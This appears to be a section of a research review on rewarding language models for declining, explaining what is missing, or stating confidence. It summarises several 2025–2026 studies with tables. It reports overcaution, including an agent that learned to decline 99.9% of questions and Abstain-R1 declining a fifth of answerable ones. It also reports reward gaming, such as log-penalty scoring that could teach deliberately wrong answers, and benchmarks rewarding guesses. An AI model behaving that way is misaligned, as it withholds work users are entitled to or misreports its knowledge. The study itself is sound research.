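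A more recent experiment with search agents had less encouraging results. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Some versions went straight to reinforcement learning, while others first imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger model. The researchers varied the share of unanswerable questions in the reinforcement learning data and tested the agents on three standard question sets, where declining to answer never counted as correct.

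| Unanswerable share of training | Correct, no imitation | Declined, no imitation | Correct, after imitation | Declined, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 55.7% | 1.8% |

Without imitation, raising the share of unanswerable questions from zero to 30% increased refusals from 0.5% to 52.2% and cut accuracy from 47.2% to 30.5%. Wrong answers also fell, from about 52% to 17%, so the agent avoided roughly two wrong answers for every right one it lost. Under the scoring rule above, this is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least half the reward for a right one. The agents that had imitated searches hardly learned to refuse, because they almost never refused to begin with and training had few refusals to reinforce.

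Shi and colleagues' reward also encourages guessing on answerable problems. Declining and answering wrongly both earn 0 on these, so a policy that recognizes a problem as solvable should guess even when it is very unlikely to be right. The reward teaches a model to spot defective questions but not to decline valid ones it can't solve, and adding more unanswerable questions would not fix this.

### Rewards for saying what is missing

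A bare "I don't know" is not much use to the dog's owner, who needs to hear that the answer depends on the dog's weight. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore rewards the explanation too. On an unanswerable question, the policy earns 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 if a judge model finds that its explanation matches a stored one. If a problem asks for x² + y without defining y, for example, the policy gets the full reward only if it points out that y is undefined. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and declining −1.

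The model started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and imitated some examples before reinforcement learning. About 30% of the questions in the reinforcement learning stage were unanswerable.

| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
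| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |

Abstain-R1 also gave the right explanation on 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 0.6% before training. Liang and colleagues say the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the starting model. But Abstain-R1's accuracy is about 10 points lower than that of a model trained the same way without unanswerable questions, and it declines one answerable question in five.

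Prompting without any training gets close to the results of training. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's refusal rate from 9.4% to 59.2% and its rate of correct explanations to 44.4%. Training still produced higher accuracy on answerable questions, 57.2% compared with 50.4% for prompting.

### Paying a model to admit ignorance

Rewards can also follow the threshold directly, by charging for wrong answers on ordinary, answerable questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, each with a different penalty for a wrong answer:

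| Penalty, c | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by only about one point, so the model mostly declined problems that it would have got wrong. A penalty of 10 reduced errors further, but the model also declined many problems that it would have got right. These results came from separate copies of the model, each trained with one penalty. When a single model was trained with varying penalties, with the penalty stated in each prompt, its refusal rate changed by only 8 points across the range, compared with 34 points for the separate copies.

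The same penalty can affect models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues added an "I don't know" option to four-option medical exam questions and trained two models with c at 1. After training, the 2-billion-parameter Granite model declined 78% of the questions, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 16%. The threshold helps explain the difference. Granite originally got just under half of the questions right, so answering everything would earn it slightly less than declining everything. Qwen originally got about two thirds right.

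Training didn't clearly improve Qwen even on the reward it was trained with. Its answers went from 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong to 55.7% right and 27.0% wrong, which lowered its average score from 0.38 to 0.29. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning alone never taught Granite to decline free-form mathematics problems, because the untrained model almost never declined and training had nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It then declined 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. The version that never declined got 66% right and 34% wrong, so declining reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points and right answers by 31.

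A reward for declining can also lead an agent to decline almost every question. Zhang and colleagues gave their search agent 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed reward for declining. Answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right exceeds the reward for declining, so a reward of 0.05 should make the agent decline only questions it has less than a 5% chance of getting right. Yet the agent that started without imitation training learned to decline 99.9% of the time.

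GRPO's formula may explain why. When seven attempts in a group are wrong and one declines, the one that declines gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the reward for declining is 0.05 or 1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. An agent that seldom succeeds early in training would produce many such groups and could learn to decline before it learned to search. Agents that had imitated good searches did not collapse in this way. With a reward of 0.2 for declining, they declined 23.9% of the questions and got 48.8% right.

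Zhang and colleagues address this by setting a different reward for declining on each question. They first estimate p, the agent's success rate on the question, and start from a reward of 1 − p^γ, where γ is a setting they call "courage". With γ at 0.2, the starting reward is 0.37 for a question the agent solves 10% of the time and 0.13 for one it solves half the time. The program then lowers the reward if the agent declines more than expected and raises it if the agent declines less. After imitation, this agent got 52.9% of questions right and declined 19.2%. It was 4 points more accurate than the agent with the fixed reward of 0.2, and the answers it gave were slightly more reliable. The experiments cover only one 7-billion-parameter model.

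### Rewards for stated confidence

Declining forces the developer to choose one threshold for everybody, although a doctor and a quiz player would want different ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give its best answer along with a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Each user can then ignore answers below a threshold of their own. The reward is

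R = V − (q − V)²

where V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one given with the same confidence loses 0.64. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

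Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score confidence, could train the policy to give wrong answers deliberately. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − ln 2 on average, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the relevant paragraphs were removed so that the model would sometimes lack evidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so a model that states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

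| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RLVR reduced the calibration error on the questions it trained on, probably because the model was overconfident and became more accurate. It made calibration worse on other tests, which is more worrying for a developer who hopes a proxy task will transfer. The new reward improved calibration in both cases with little or no loss of accuracy, but an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a similar method with theirs on MATH and found that models trained for a particular penalty scored higher whenever errors were penalized.

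### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Even a developer who knows how to train a more cautious model may have little incentive to release it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses. The model that guesses will score higher on all nine, though most people would rather use the one that admits uncertainty.

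Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions of existing benchmarks and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. This penalty is the threshold formula solved for c, so a target of 75% means a penalty of 3 points. They argue that adding more specialized hallucination tests would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested mostly ignored such instructions, but developers had little reason to train models to follow them when few benchmarks used them.

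AA-Omniscience, a test made up of factual questions, does penalize guessing. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes the scores in *All evaluations*. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In one set of results, the three lowest rates were 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but neither had one of the three lowest hallucination rates.

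A large model can therefore know a lot and still guess more readily than a small one. But these rates don't show how much of the guessing comes from RLVR, because the models also differ in size, pre-training and later training, and a developer may have trained one of them to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that pre-training alone can produce false statements, even when the training text has no errors. To isolate the effect of RLVR, a researcher would have to compare the same model before and after RLVR, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with *Tulu 3*.

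The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. Suppose one model answers 67% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest, which is about 20% of all questions. A model that answers only 20% correctly would make as many errors with a rate of 25%.

### Beyond questions of fact

Most of this evidence concerns questions with one right answer or none, and much less of it covers the kinds of uncertainty that arise in open-ended work. The main evidence on contested matters is *AbstentionBench*, which includes moral dilemmas and other questions whose answers depend on a person's viewpoint. Kirichenko and colleagues found that even Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall in their tests, handled such questions inconsistently and often answered definitively. The 24% drop for reasoning models is an average over many kinds of question, so the effect on contested ones could be larger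 or smaller. The benchmark also checks only whether a model avoids a definite answer, whereas someone who asks about a disputed policy may want a fair account of the main positions. The confidence reward doesn't help with contested questions, because it needs a right answer to compare the confidence with.

When a request is ambiguous, the best response may be a question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover such cases. Giving the reward after a single response discourages asking. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and the policy can answer either one perfectly. Guessing the meaning gets an average reward of 0.5, while asking gets 0 because the exchange ends before the user replies. If training continued through the reply and subtracted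 0.1 for the delay, asking would get 0.9. Abstain-R1 rewards a related skill, naming a missing fact, but Liang and colleagues deliberately left out requests whose meaning is unclear. Abstain-R1 also compares each explanation with a single stored one, so it could reject a different but equally helpful question.

When a problem has several good answers, a model has no reason to say "I don't know". A baker who asks how to cut costs, for example, wants suggestions. A checker for single-answer questions has to reject lists, because otherwise a policy could earn full reward by listing every possible answer. Training with such a checker therefore rewards committing to one answer, and the policy might also do this when it gives advice. The sharp fall in hypotheses after training on logic puzzles is consistent with this, but that experiment measured mathematical reasoning. None of the experiments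 described here tested whether RLVR makes a model offer fewer alternatives when it gives advice.
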